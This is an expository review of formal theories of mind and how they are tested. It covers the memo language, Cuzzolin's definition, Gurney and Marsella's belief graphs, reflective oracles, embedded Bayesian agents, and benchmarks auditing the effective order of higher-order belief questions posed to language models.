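Any general-purpose language could carry out memo's calculations, but Chandra and colleagues argue that memo embodies a theory because of the programs it does not allow. Suppose that Ali will be in one of two bars, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and Zoe wants to find him. Her chance of finding him is 0.6 at best. In an ordinary probabilistic language, one can easily write a program that gives extra weight to every outcome in which they meet. If meeting him is worth 10 to her, they meet more than 99.99% of the time in this program, as if she could read his mind or control his choice. memo tracks who chooses each variable and who knows it, and its compiler rejects such a program. Zoe has to choose by expected utility, given her beliefs about Ali.

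The memo language has no built-in facts about bars, trucks or walls, so a modeller writes these separately, in Python for example. memo then uses them to compute agents' beliefs and choices. In the 2017 food-truck model, by contrast, the code for reasoning about minds was mixed with the code for measuring distances between parking spots.

Chandra and colleagues do not adopt any one of the existing general multi-agent formalisms from game theory and computer science, because the best choice depends on the situation. A decentralised POMDP, for example, is enough for agents who share a goal but see different things. An I-POMDP could also represent such cases, but would make them needlessly hard to compute. In memo, a modeller can write any of these formalisms or combine them. One program could describe an observer trying to infer what five agents think, where two of them compete and three cooperate.

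This is a good reason not to use an I-POMDP for every problem, but problems that need one are just as hard to solve when written in memo. The language makes higher-order beliefs precise, but someone still has to decide which features a situation needs, including how many "thinks" statements to nest and what the innermost agent assumes.

Treating theories of mind as languages also makes it possible to compare them. Chandra and colleagues describe memo-junior, a reduced version of memo that lacks "thinks" and "observes" but keeps "knows". In their example task, a child discovers that a sweet box contains a pencil and has to say what a friend outside the room will expect to find in it. A memo program can represent the friend as thinking that the box contains sweets, but the closest memo-junior program gives the friend access to the actual contents, so it predicts that the friend will say "pencil",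 as three-year-olds do. Both versions include "wants", which does not need a nested model. This fits the finding that children understand other people's desires before false beliefs.

Chandra and colleagues also point out that "knows" appears 87 times in memo's 24 published example models, and "thinks" 43 times. These counts are better evidence of what programmers find convenient than of how children develop.

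### A mapping from agents to models

Cuzzolin asks what a machine would have to learn in order to have a theory of mind, whatever technique it used. The definition has two steps:

- A learning process f takes an agent a in an environment e and produces a model m.
- The model m takes an environment, as the observer perceives it, and produces a set of "insights" about the agent, such as its intention, its emotional state or its next decision.

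In symbols, f: A × E → M and m: E → O, where A is the set of agents, E the set of environments, M the set of models and O the set of possible insights. In a second version, f depends only on the class of agent, and both f and m change over time. For example, an observer might apply a model of children to a street where some children have just noticed an ice cream van. The insights could be that the children want ice cream and will probably cross the road.

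Cuzzolin adds eight principles, drawn from psychology, neuroscience and AI:

1. The observer keeps updating its models from experience.
2. When it has no evidence about an agent, it uses its own thinking as a model.
3. It learns both by watching and by interacting.
4. It combines simulation with forming and testing hypotheses.
5. It looks for new evidence when the existing evidence is ambiguous.
6. It can handle higher-order theory of mind.
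7. It produces many kinds of insight.
8. It takes account of uncertainty, because nobody can observe mental states directly.

Cuzzolin uses these principles to review existing work. Reinforcement learning fits the first principle well because it involves continual learning, but it does not use the learner's own thinking as a model of others. Few Bayesian methods combine their treatment of uncertainty with lifelong learning, and almost all approaches rely on either simulation or theory, not both.

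The definition covers most of the proposals described so far, but it is too broad to distinguish theory of mind from other kinds of prediction. Cuzzolin contrasts theory of mind with systems that predict where road users will move without explaining why. Yet such a system could learn one model for cyclists and another for pedestrians, and output each person's most likely next move. A next move counts as an insight, so the system would satisfy the formula, and only the principles could exclude it.

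Higher-order belief also appears only in the principles. In the moved-key example, Anna's model of Ben could output "Ben probably believes that the key is in the drawer" or "Ben believes that Anna believes that the key is in the drawer", because O may contain anything. But the formula does not define what the second statement means or how it relates to a model that Ben has of Anna. One could fill this gap by giving Ben his own learning process and letting Anna's insights about him include his insights about her, but O would then have to contain insights about insights, and so on without end. Harsanyi faced the same regress in describing players' beliefs, and type spaces solve it.

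The second and fourth principles require a machine to use simulation, which is one side's answer to an open question about human psychology. A program that predicted people's beliefs and actions perfectly without consulting its own thinking would violate both principles, but it would be odd to conclude that the program had no theory of mind.

Cuzzolin calls this the first rigorous formal definition of machine theory of mind. That broad claim is hard to accept because the I-POMDP, which dates from 2005, already defines an artificial agent with beliefs about other agents' beliefs, and specifies those beliefs in more detail than Cuzzolin's formula does. Zhu and colleagues' 2025 framework also came earlier, though the beliefs in it concern only levels of reasoning. It is more plausible to claim only that Cuzzolin defines the learning problem without choosing a technique for solving it, and states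 explicitly what a solution should do.

### Belief as a product of what someone has encountered

Nikolos Gurney and Stacy Marsella ask how to get from a person's history to that person's beliefs, a question that Cuzzolin's formula leaves to the learner. *The Theory of Mind Utility* illustrates their answer with a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If Sam has seen only the label, she believes the bag contains chocolate. If a trusted friend has told her to ignore the label because the bag contains popcorn, she believes it contains popcorn. If she has never come across the bag, she has no belief about its contents. To attribute the right belief to her, an observer must know what she has encountered, in what order and from whom.

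The theory consists of five definitions:

1. A local epistemic world model is a graph that an observer builds for one occasion. It has nodes for agents and for states of affairs, including some that are not actual. Arrows between them have types, such as belief, desire or trust, and a strength from 0 to 1. Each arrow also has a score for how well the observer can see the relationship and another for how reliable it has proved in the past.
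2. Each agent has an ordered history of what it has encountered, a level of sophistication and a time stamp.
3. The observer can add agents as other agents see them, up to a limited depth.
4. The observer generates possible beliefs one at a time, scores how well each explains the target's behaviour, and stops when it is confident enough or has reached its limit.
5. A failed attempt leaves a residue, which makes the observer rely less on the relationships that led it astray.

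With Ben as the observer, the moved-key example fits into one graph. It has three agent nodes, two state nodes and three belief arrows:

| Agent | State that the belief arrow points to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | Key in the jar | He watched Anna move it. |
| Anna | Key in the jar | She moved it. |
| Ben as Anna sees him | Key in the drawer | As far as she knows, he last saw it there. |

The third row gives Ben's third-order belief that Anna believes that he believes the key is in the drawer. "Ben as Anna sees him" is a separate agent with a shorter history than Ben's.

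The graph has no natural place for Anna's 0.9. A strength of 0.9 on the third arrow would mean that, in Anna's view, Ben is 90% sure the key is in the drawer, but in the story she is 90% sure that he is certain of it. The modeller could add a node for "Ben looked" and give Anna a belief of strength 0.1 in it, but the definitions include no rule for how this number should affect the third arrow. The omission is deliberate, because Gurney and Marsella hold that people settle on one account of another person's beliefs and attach an overall level of confidence to it, instead of keeping a probability for every possibility.

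If the observer has sophistication S and thinks that the target has sophistication S′, the recursive tree of agents within agents can be no deeper than the smaller of the two. The tree also narrows as it deepens. Beyond the first level, the number of branches at depth k is S × ρᵏ, rounded down, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The simulation uses S = 3 and ρ = 0.5 by default, which gives 0.75 at depth 2 and therefore no branches. A check of reasoning at this depth uses ρ = 0.8 instead, which gives one branch. A separate procedure called self-projection estimates how the observer's own beliefs look to the target, so it could supply the third row of the table, but it covers only that one step.

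The simulation calculates confidence as 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…, where f₁, f₂, … are the scores of the explanations tried so far. If three incompatible explanations each score 0.6, confidence reaches 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, above the simulation's threshold of 0.9. The observer then accepts one of them, although the other two score just as high. Gurney and Marsella acknowledge that high confidence means only that the behaviour makes sense, not that the chosen explanation is the only one that fits.

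In an example of residue, an observer is convinced that Sam thinks the bag contains pickles. The observer considers only explanations that involve pickles, all of which fit badly, so the attempt at explanation fails. In the simulation, the credibility of the arrow from Sam to "pickles" then falls from 1 to about 0.59. This is below 0.7, the threshold at which the observer refuses to consider anything else, so the next attempt includes popcorn and succeeds. The credibility slowly recovers towards 0.83 but never returns to 1. Since this is above the threshold, the observer may eventually go back to insisting on pickles.

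### How the theory compares with its rivals

Gurney and Marsella compare their theory with Bayesian theory of mind and dynamic epistemic logic on whether each can use trust to settle a conflict between sources, distinguish a false belief from no belief, distinguish belief from desire, and represent the effects of a failed attempt. They accept that Bayesian theory of mind distinguishes belief from desire as directly as theirs does. They say that dynamic epistemic logic tracks the order of events but needs an extension to represent degrees of trust.

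Their main objection to the Bayesian approach is that it generally takes beliefs as inputs and does not derive them from what someone has encountered. This is not quite fair to the food-truck models, in which the student starts with some belief and updates it after each observation. Those models do lack testimony, but it is not hard to add. Suppose Sam initially thinks popcorn and chocolate equally likely, and knows that labels are right 80% of the time and her friend 95% of the time. If the two sources are independent, her probability for popcorn is

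(0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.19 / 0.23 ≈ 0.83.

A stronger point in the theory's favour is that it distinguishes a false belief from no belief. In the graph, an agent who has never heard of the bag has no arrow to its contents. A probability distribution over the contents would always give that agent some opinion about them.

In Gurney and Marsella's theory, the observer has to score how well a belief explains someone's behaviour, which requires some idea of what a person with that belief would do. Inverse planning provides such predictions, but Gurney and Marsella assign them to other processes and leave the scoring function open. They suggest that their theory could supply beliefs to a Bayesian model, which would then infer goals.

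They have tested the theory only in simulation, not with people, to show that the five definitions work together. In the simulated popcorn task, the full model attributes the right belief to Sam. It still does so if either the special status of trusted sources or the friend's instruction to ignore the label is removed, but it outputs "chocolate" if both are removed.

The order of information should matter most when Sam trusts two conflicting sources equally. The Bayesian calculation above gives the same answer whichever source comes first, so an experiment could distinguish the two approaches. The simulation cannot distinguish them because its scoring function ignores order.

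## Agents that predict themselves and one another: reflective oracles

In the food-truck experiments, the observer predicts a student who is not trying to predict the observer. When two agents try to predict each other, each has to account for the other's predictions about it. Finite nesting avoids this circularity by treating the other agent as a simpler reasoner. Game theorists and computer scientists have asked whether equally powerful agents can learn to predict one another.

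### Why equals are missing from each other's hypotheses

In matching pennies, Anna and Ben each show one side of a coin. Anna wins if the sides match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose Anna has a program that correctly predicts every opponent whose moves a program could generate. Ben can run her program, see what it predicts he will do, and do the opposite. A program can generate these moves too, but Anna's program predicts each one wrongly. So no program can correctly predict every such opponent. In 1987 the economist Ken Binmore used an argument of this kind against the idea of a perfectly rational player.

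An agent that can predict everything computable must itself be uncomputable. The best-known example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI gives a positive prior probability to every environment that a program could generate, with more weight on shorter programs. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and plans infinitely far ahead. But no program generates AIXI's own behaviour, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not among the first one's hypotheses. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that neither agent's predictions are then guaranteed to become accurate.

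Adding the missing hypothesis does not help. If Anna adds Ben's strategy to her list, her beliefs change, and her best response may change too. Ben then has to add her new strategy to his list, which may change his best response, and so on. The agents need a set of hypotheses that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

### The grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this requirement in 1993. They called it a grain of truth, because each player's prior has to give at least a little probability to what is actually the case. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, define it for a class of strategies. The class contains a grain of truth if two conditions hold for every player:

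- Whatever strategies from the class the others use, the player's beliefs give positive probability to everything that has positive probability in reality.
- At least one best response to the player's beliefs is also in the class.

The first condition is enough for accurate prediction. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 implies that the player's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if the other players keep learning and changing. If Anna's prior probability for the true hypothesis is 1/1,000, her expected total prediction loss is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however long the game lasts.

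Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to repeated games in which players see all past actions and know their own payoffs. If every player has a grain of truth and best responds to its beliefs, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. The players do not have to know the others' payoffs or assume that anyone else is rational.

A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a small example. In each round, both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let the class contain, for each round t, the strategy "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", along with the version that never defects first. After any defection, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best response is to do the same. Before that, the best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough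 to defect soon. This strategy is also in the class, so two such players eventually either cooperate forever or defect forever.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this example stops working if Tit for Tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move, is added to the class, because the best response then falls outside it. They describe this as typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers. Finding a large class that contains a grain of truth became known as the grain of truth problem.

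### Why it looked impossible

The difficulty arises in matching pennies, where Anna wins if the two coins match and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose that both use deterministic strategies and have learned to predict each other. If Anna predicts that Ben will show heads, she shows heads too. But if Ben predicts this, he shows tails, so at least one of their predictions must be wrong.

Two players who predict each other accurately therefore have to randomise, and the accurate prediction is "heads with probability one half". But a player who best responds will randomise only if both moves have exactly the same expected utility, and then any other choice would be just as good.

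Dean Foster and Peyton Young turned this into an impossibility theorem in 2001 by adding small random amounts to the payoffs. Suppose Anna gets 1 + d for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. She is indifferent only if she believes Ben will show heads with probability exactly 1/(2 + d), which is about 0.476 for d = 0.1. If d is drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of a tie is zero, so Anna has a single best move. Ben either fails to predict that move or predicts it and does not take advantage of it.

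John Nachbar had published a related result in 1997. As Wyeth and colleagues present it, in repeated games such as matching pennies no class of strategies can meet four conditions at once:

- Learnability: each player learns to predict the others.
- Caution and symmetry: the class still contains a strategy after simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- Purity: for every randomised strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that always picks an action to which the randomised strategy gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
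- Consistency: each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Solving the grain of truth problem requires the first and last conditions, so a class flexible enough to meet the second condition must violate purity.

### An oracle that answers questions about itself

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A halting oracle, for example, determines whether a given program ever stops. Questions about programs that use an oracle normally require a stronger oracle, and so on up a hierarchy. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano replaced this hierarchy with a single reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle.

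The programs can toss coins, so they have output probabilities. A query consists of a program T, an input x and a number p between 0 and 1. It asks whether T, given x and access to the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. Leike and colleagues require the following:

- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers no.
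- Otherwise, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

The obvious threat to such an oracle is a program designed to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The program queries the oracle on whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. This self-reference resembles that of the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox.

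1. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer should have been no.
2. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer should have been yes.
3. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. This is neither above nor below the threshold, so the oracle is allowed to randomise.

The same solution works for other thresholds. If the contrary program queries the oracle with a threshold of 0.7, the oracle answers yes 30% of the time, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

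The third rule also covers programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle has to answer yes for every p below 0.3 and no for every p above 0.5, but it may give either answer in between. In the stricter definition that Wyeth and colleagues use, it switches from yes to no at a single point, say 0.4, so it treats the program as one that outputs 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. An agent can locate this point to within a thousandth in ten queries by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

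It remains to show that one oracle can answer all queries consistently. The proof starts with a candidate, which is an infinite table that gives the probability of a yes for every query and the probability of each output for every program. Two rules determine which tables may follow it:

1. The new answers depend on the old output probabilities. The oracle answers yes if the probability of a 1 is above p and no if it is below. If the two are equal, any probability of a yes is allowed.
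2. The new output probabilities come from running each program for one step. If the program stops with an output, that output gets probability 1. If it tosses a coin or queries the oracle, its output probabilities are the average of those for the two ways it could continue, weighted by how likely each one is.

A table that may follow itself is a reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues prove that one exists using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that games have Nash equilibria. The theorem requires that if two tables may follow a given table, every mixture of them may too. An oracle limited to definite yes or no answers would violate this condition at ties, which are also where the contrary program creates a problem.

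### From the oracle to rational play

An agent with two possible actions can use the oracle to find the better one. Let V₁ and V₂ be the expected utilities of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than one half. The agent takes the first action if the answer is yes and the second if it is no. If the actions are equally good, the oracle's answer may be random, so the agent's choice may be random too.

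Suppose Anna and Ben play one round of matching pennies in this way. Let a be the probability that Anna shows heads and b the probability that Ben does.

1. Heads is worth b to Anna and tails is worth 1 − b, so her program outputs 1 with probability (b − (1 − b) + 1)/2 = b.
2. Heads is worth 1 − a to Ben and tails is worth a, so his program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.
3. If b were above one half, the oracle would answer yes to Anna and she would show heads for certain. Ben's program would then output 1 with probability 0, so he would show tails for certain and b would be 0, a contradiction.
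4. If b were below one half, Anna would show tails for certain and Ben would show heads for certain, so b would be 1, again a contradiction.

So b must be one half, and by the same reasoning so must a. Both agents randomise as the Nash equilibrium requires, although neither set out to, because the oracle breaks their ties in the only consistent way.

Leike and colleagues use this idea to solve the grain of truth problem. Their class consists of all environments that programs with access to a given reflective oracle can generate, including every computable environment. They prove that the class contains a Bayesian mixture of all its environments. They also prove that for every environment in the class, including the mixture, some program with the oracle can carry out an optimal policy. An agent that considers the whole class can therefore meet another such agent and still have the true environment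 among its hypotheses.

The result is compatible with the impossibility theorems because its assumptions differ. The class violates Nachbar's purity condition. For example, it contains a strategy that in round t asks the oracle about the t-th program on the list of all programs and then does the opposite, so no deterministic strategy in the class can match it in every round. Foster and Young's argument needs payoffs that can vary by arbitrary real numbers, but there are only countably many programs. The oracle can also make two expected utilities exactly equal through its answers about programs that never halt.

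Leike and colleagues inferred from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem that Bayesian agents of this kind converge to a Nash equilibrium in known repeated games, but they did not construct the class of strategies that the theorem requires. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, constructed this class. They also corrected the earlier claim that each agent must know that the others are Bayesian.

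### When the agents do not know the game

Agents whose priors contain a grain of truth can still fail to learn to play well if they also have to learn what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies. Anna keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and Ben always shows heads, so she wins two-thirds of the rounds and he wins one-third. Each could do better, but each has a dogmatic prior and is almost certain that any departure from the current pattern will reduce all future rewards to zero. Given those beliefs, sticking to the pattern is a best response. Neither ever departs from it, so neither discovers the mistake, even though both priors gave the truth positive probability.

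Thompson sampling solves this by making the agents explore. Each agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then picks again. An agent with a dogmatic prior will eventually pick an environment in which departing from the pattern is safe, and learn that it is. Leike and colleagues state that if all agents use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is within any chosen margin of a best response tends to 1. This holds for every computable game, even if the agents do not know at the start that other agents exist.

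Wyeth and colleagues give more complete proofs for unknown games and extend them to any finite number of actions and observations. They change the oracle to distinguish agent programs from environment programs, so that it assigns an agent's missing probability to actions and an environment's to observations. They also show that Thompson sampling needs a prior whose probabilities add up to 1. The priors in AIXI and similar theories usually add up to less, so an agent sampling from one could get stuck while trying to pick an environment.

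These agents learn only about situations that arise, so they may respond badly to moves that nobody makes and can hold false beliefs about one another that are never tested in play.

### Agents that belong to the world they predict

Mutual prediction is also a practical problem when several agents learn together. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a stable environment, but each agent's environment changes as the others learn. In methods with co-player learning awareness, an agent therefore estimates how its own actions will affect what the others learn. For example, Anna might cooperate today because she expects Ben to learn from it and cooperate more tomorrow.

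Meulemans and colleagues point out that many such algorithms implicitly assume that the other agents are not doing the same. If Ben is also trying to influence what Anna learns, her model of him as a simple learner is wrong. Adding another level would only move the error up by one, as in any finitely nested model.

Their alternative is an embedded Bayesian agent, which treats itself as part of the world it predicts. AIXI considers possible environments and regards its own actions as free choices that come from outside. An embedded agent considers possible universes. Each universe λ assigns probabilities to whole histories, including the agent's own actions. After the history h, the agent predicts its own next action a with the mixture

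ρ(a | h) = Σ w(λ | h) λ(a | h),

where w(λ | h) is its current probability for universe λ. Once it has acted, it updates on the action as it would on any other observation:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).

The agent then uses the new weights to predict what it will observe. It can therefore learn something about other agents from its own behaviour. This makes sense if, for example, several AI systems are copies of the same model, or if different agents have reached the same solution to a problem. Meulemans and colleagues call such resemblances functional similarities.

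The agent compares actions by what it would expect to observe if it learned that it had taken each one, as in evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, it would consider only what each action would bring about, not what the action would reveal. For this comparison, ρ must give every action a positive probability after every history, because otherwise the agent could not condition on taking it. Including one universe in which everything is random is enough to ensure this.

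### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The two theories differ on a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and its exact copy. According to causal decision theory, the agent should defect, because its choice has no effect on the copy and defecting raises its payoff by 1 whatever the copy does. According to evidential decision theory, it should cooperate, because the copy will almost certainly make the same choice, and the agent's payoff is 2 if both cooperate but 1 if both defect.

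The agents may not know at first that they are copies. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, two identical embedded agents play repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to the other having exactly the same strategy and 1 − α to the other's strategy being an independent draw from the same prior. Cooperating gains 1 if the other is a copy, because both get 2 instead of 1, and loses 1 otherwise. The agent therefore cooperates once its probability of facing a copy is above one half.

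After k rounds of mutual defection, the odds that the other agent is a copy are α to (1 − α)mₖ, where mₖ is the probability that a randomly drawn strategy would have defected in all k rounds. Suppose α is 0.4, m₁ is 0.8 and m₂ is 0.6.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability that the other is a copy | Choice in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.53 | Cooperate |

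From the third round on, both cooperate, and each further match makes the copy hypothesis more likely. If α were small enough, they would defect forever, so the outcome depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favors a large α, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

### Embedded equilibria

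Mutual cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, so Meulemans and colleagues define two new kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is an evidential best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs give the right probabilities for everything that happens, but may be wrong about what would follow from actions the agent never takes.

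In an embedded equilibrium, all agents instead evaluate such actions using a shared probability distribution over possible universes, which specifies how their policies depend on one another. If this distribution makes the two prisoners always act alike, a cooperator who considers defecting expects the other to defect too, so has no reason to switch. If the distribution makes the other agents' policies independent, the definition gives the Nash equilibria.

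In repeated games, embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, and to an approximate embedded equilibrium if they all use the same mixture of universes. But the shared mixture comes from outside the theory, for example from a designer or from facts about kinship. The choice of mixture determines whether cooperation counts as rational, so the definition is only as informative as the reasons for choosing one mixture over another.

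The subjective version has a more serious weakness. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in games where agents also have to learn about their rewards and may not see one another's actions, every combination of deterministic policies is part of some subjective embedded equilibrium. Knowing that agents have reached such an equilibrium therefore does not narrow down which deterministic policies they follow. An agent can believe that any other action would be disastrous and never find out otherwise, as with the dogmatic priors. The result also holds for the corresponding version of Nash equilibrium for agents that do not model themselves.

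### The reflective universal inductor

The grain of truth problem is harder for embedded agents, because the true universe contains the agent. If the agent changes its prior, its behaviour changes, and so does the universe it is trying to predict. Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to this case and offer an alternative, the reflective universal inductor.

An ordinary universal inductor predicts sequences by mixing all the programs that could generate them, with more weight on shorter ones. Those programs cannot consult the inductor's own predictions, but in the reflective version they can. A hypothesis may therefore describe Ben as predicting Anna with the same inductor she uses to predict him. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists. They also prove that a prior weighted towards simplicity always links the agent's own policy to its environment, so the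 agents need no special assumption to take similarities into account.

### What "infinite-order theory of mind" means

Meulemans and colleagues say that these agents achieve infinite-order theory of mind without building a belief hierarchy level by level. The claim rests on the convergence theorem, which states that if an agent's prior has a grain of truth, its predictions of its own actions and observations come to match the true probabilities, even when the universe contains other agents that are predicting it in the same way. Their mutual predictions are then consistent, and no agent underestimates another at any level of reasoning.

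On a strict reading, this is not higher-order belief, because the theorem guarantees only accurate predictions of actions and observations. Suppose Ben goes to the drawer every morning. In one universe he believes that the key is there, and in another he goes out of habit and has no belief about the key. If everything Anna will do and see has the same probability in both universes, she can never tell them apart from her observations. She can predict Ben perfectly while giving most of her probability to the universe in which he goes out of habit. The theorem also doesn't identify any part of her state as her belief about what Ben thinks she believes.

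On a more generous reading, the hypotheses contain the higher-order beliefs. A universe that describes Ben as a Bayesian agent includes his probabilities for various universes, and those universes include Anna and her probabilities. Such a description fixes his beliefs about her beliefs at every order, much as a type does in a type space. If Anna gives this universe a high probability, she has beliefs about his beliefs implicitly, just as an agent in epistemic logic implicitly believes the consequences of its explicit beliefs. Philosophers who attribute beliefs to any system whose behavior can be reliably predicted by describing it as having beliefs would probably accept this.

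The second reading shows that the agents can represent beliefs of every order, which a finitely nested agent cannot. But the theorem does not guarantee that they will settle on hypotheses that contain the right beliefs, or any beliefs at all. Meulemans and colleagues also use the term "consistent mutual prediction", which describes what they prove more accurately.

### What the solution costs

No program can implement a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to each of its answers. Their algorithm lists all possible queries. At stage k, it looks for answers to the first k queries that are consistent when every program involved runs for at most k steps. It then tries to extend these answers to the next query and backtracks if it cannot. The answers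 eventually converge, but someone who stops the program early can't tell how far its answers still are from the oracle's. Some other reflective oracles are not limit-computable.

The agents must also share an oracle, which matters most when a game has several equilibria. Suppose that Anna and Ben both win if their coins match. One consistent reflective oracle might lead both to show heads, and another might lead both to show tails. If Anna used the first and Ben the second, each would be certain of a match and both would lose. A shared oracle thus partly takes the place of agreement on an equilibrium in ordinary game theory. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify assuming that people share an oracle, but they speculate that the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

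The reflective universal inductor has a similar drawback. Its hypotheses cover agents that use the same inductor, so agents that use it to predict one another in effect start from a common prior, though their experiences may later differ.

Planning is limited too, because Meulemans and colleagues' universal agents can only approximate how good each action is. Their paper also studies agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and use their self-model to predict what they will do after that. As the self-model learns that the agent keeps planning this way, the effective horizon should grow. The proof that such agents end up planning optimally needs a further condition, which fails for mixtures weighted by simplicity. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this condition by making the agents plan further ahead, and more accurately, over time. The agents still plan only a limited number of steps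 ahead at any given moment, and the guarantees apply only in the long run.

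## Higher-order belief in language models: what the tests measure

Many benchmarks test higher-order belief in language models with questions such as "Where does Anna think Ben thinks the key is?" Researchers usually set a question's order by counting the "thinks that" phrases in it, but this count does not show that answering the question requires reasoning through that many layers of belief.

### Counting events instead of phrases

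You and colleagues propose a measure called effective order, which depends on the story as well as the question. Take the earlier question of where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks a cake is. It has four layers: where Amy thinks the cake is, where she thinks Ben thinks it is, and so on down to the full question. For each layer, one looks for the latest event that settles it:

- An event settles the outermost layer if it determined Amy's own belief.
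- It settles a deeper layer if Amy observed it and each further agent in the chain either observed it together with the agent before, or did so while that agent was watching.
- Mistaken impressions count. If Amy wrongly thinks that Dan saw a move, that move can settle what she thinks he believes.

Let sⱼ be the event that settles layer j of a question with k layers. The question's effective order is the number of distinct events among s₁, …, sₖ. A question has full effective order if this number is k.

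If all four watch together as the cake goes into the fridge, and nothing else happens, that event determines the answer at every layer of belief, so the effective order is 1.

Now suppose that people leave one at a time. Those who remain see each person go, and nobody comes back.

| Event | Who watches | Where the cake goes | Deepest layer the event settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan | Fridge | Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks |
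| 2 (Dan has left) | Amy, Ben and Carol | Shelf | Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks |
| 3 (Carol has left) | Amy and Ben | Cupboard | Amy thinks Ben thinks |
| 4 (Ben has left) | Amy | Table | Amy thinks |

The answer is again the fridge, but four events determine the four layers, so the effective order is 4. A respondent who remembers only the last move will answer "table".

### What the older benchmarks require

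You et al. applied this measure to the hardest questions in three benchmarks. ToMi (2019) and Hi-ToM (2023) use stories in which people enter and leave rooms while objects move. Hi-ToM adds public and private claims, some of them deceptive. ExploreToM (2025) uses a program to generate stories that language models get wrong.

| Benchmark | Questions at the highest level | Order by wording | Mean effective order | Share with full effective order |
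|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 1,998 | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 3,298 | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 120 | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions have an effective order of 4, and 89 have an effective order of 1 or 2. About half of the lost layers drop out because an added agent saw the same event that settles the layer outside it. In a third of cases, the agents left at different times but nobody moved the object in between. In the rest, a single statement in the story settles several layers.

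In 85% of the fourth-order questions, the right answer matches either the answer to a lower-order question or the object's real location.

A benchmark can be difficult without testing higher-order belief. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, note that the accuracy of two older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, fell to 9% and 0% on ExploreToM's adversarial stories. Yet hardly any of ExploreToM's second-order questions about locations depend on two separate events.

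The audit is also relevant to Street et al.'s finding that language models match adults at higher-order theory of mind. Statements in their benchmark are labeled up to level six, but the level counts the respondent and every mental-state verb, so the deepest statements nest only three or four layers. You et al. used a language model to identify the events behind each layer and found a mean effective order of 2 at level six. In 10 of the 21 true statements with at least three layers, the story gives the nested mental state explicitly.

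### A test with certified questions

For their own benchmark, HopToM, You and colleagues designed each pattern of who observed what before writing the story. The patterns include secret observers, people who are present but not paying attention, mistaken reports and news that arrives late. The benchmark has 100 interactions, each written as both a narrative and a dialogue. Each version has five questions of full effective order, one at each order from one to five, and four control questions with lower-order shortcuts.

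Four frontier models answered in their own words, without extended thinking:

| Model | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Average | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |

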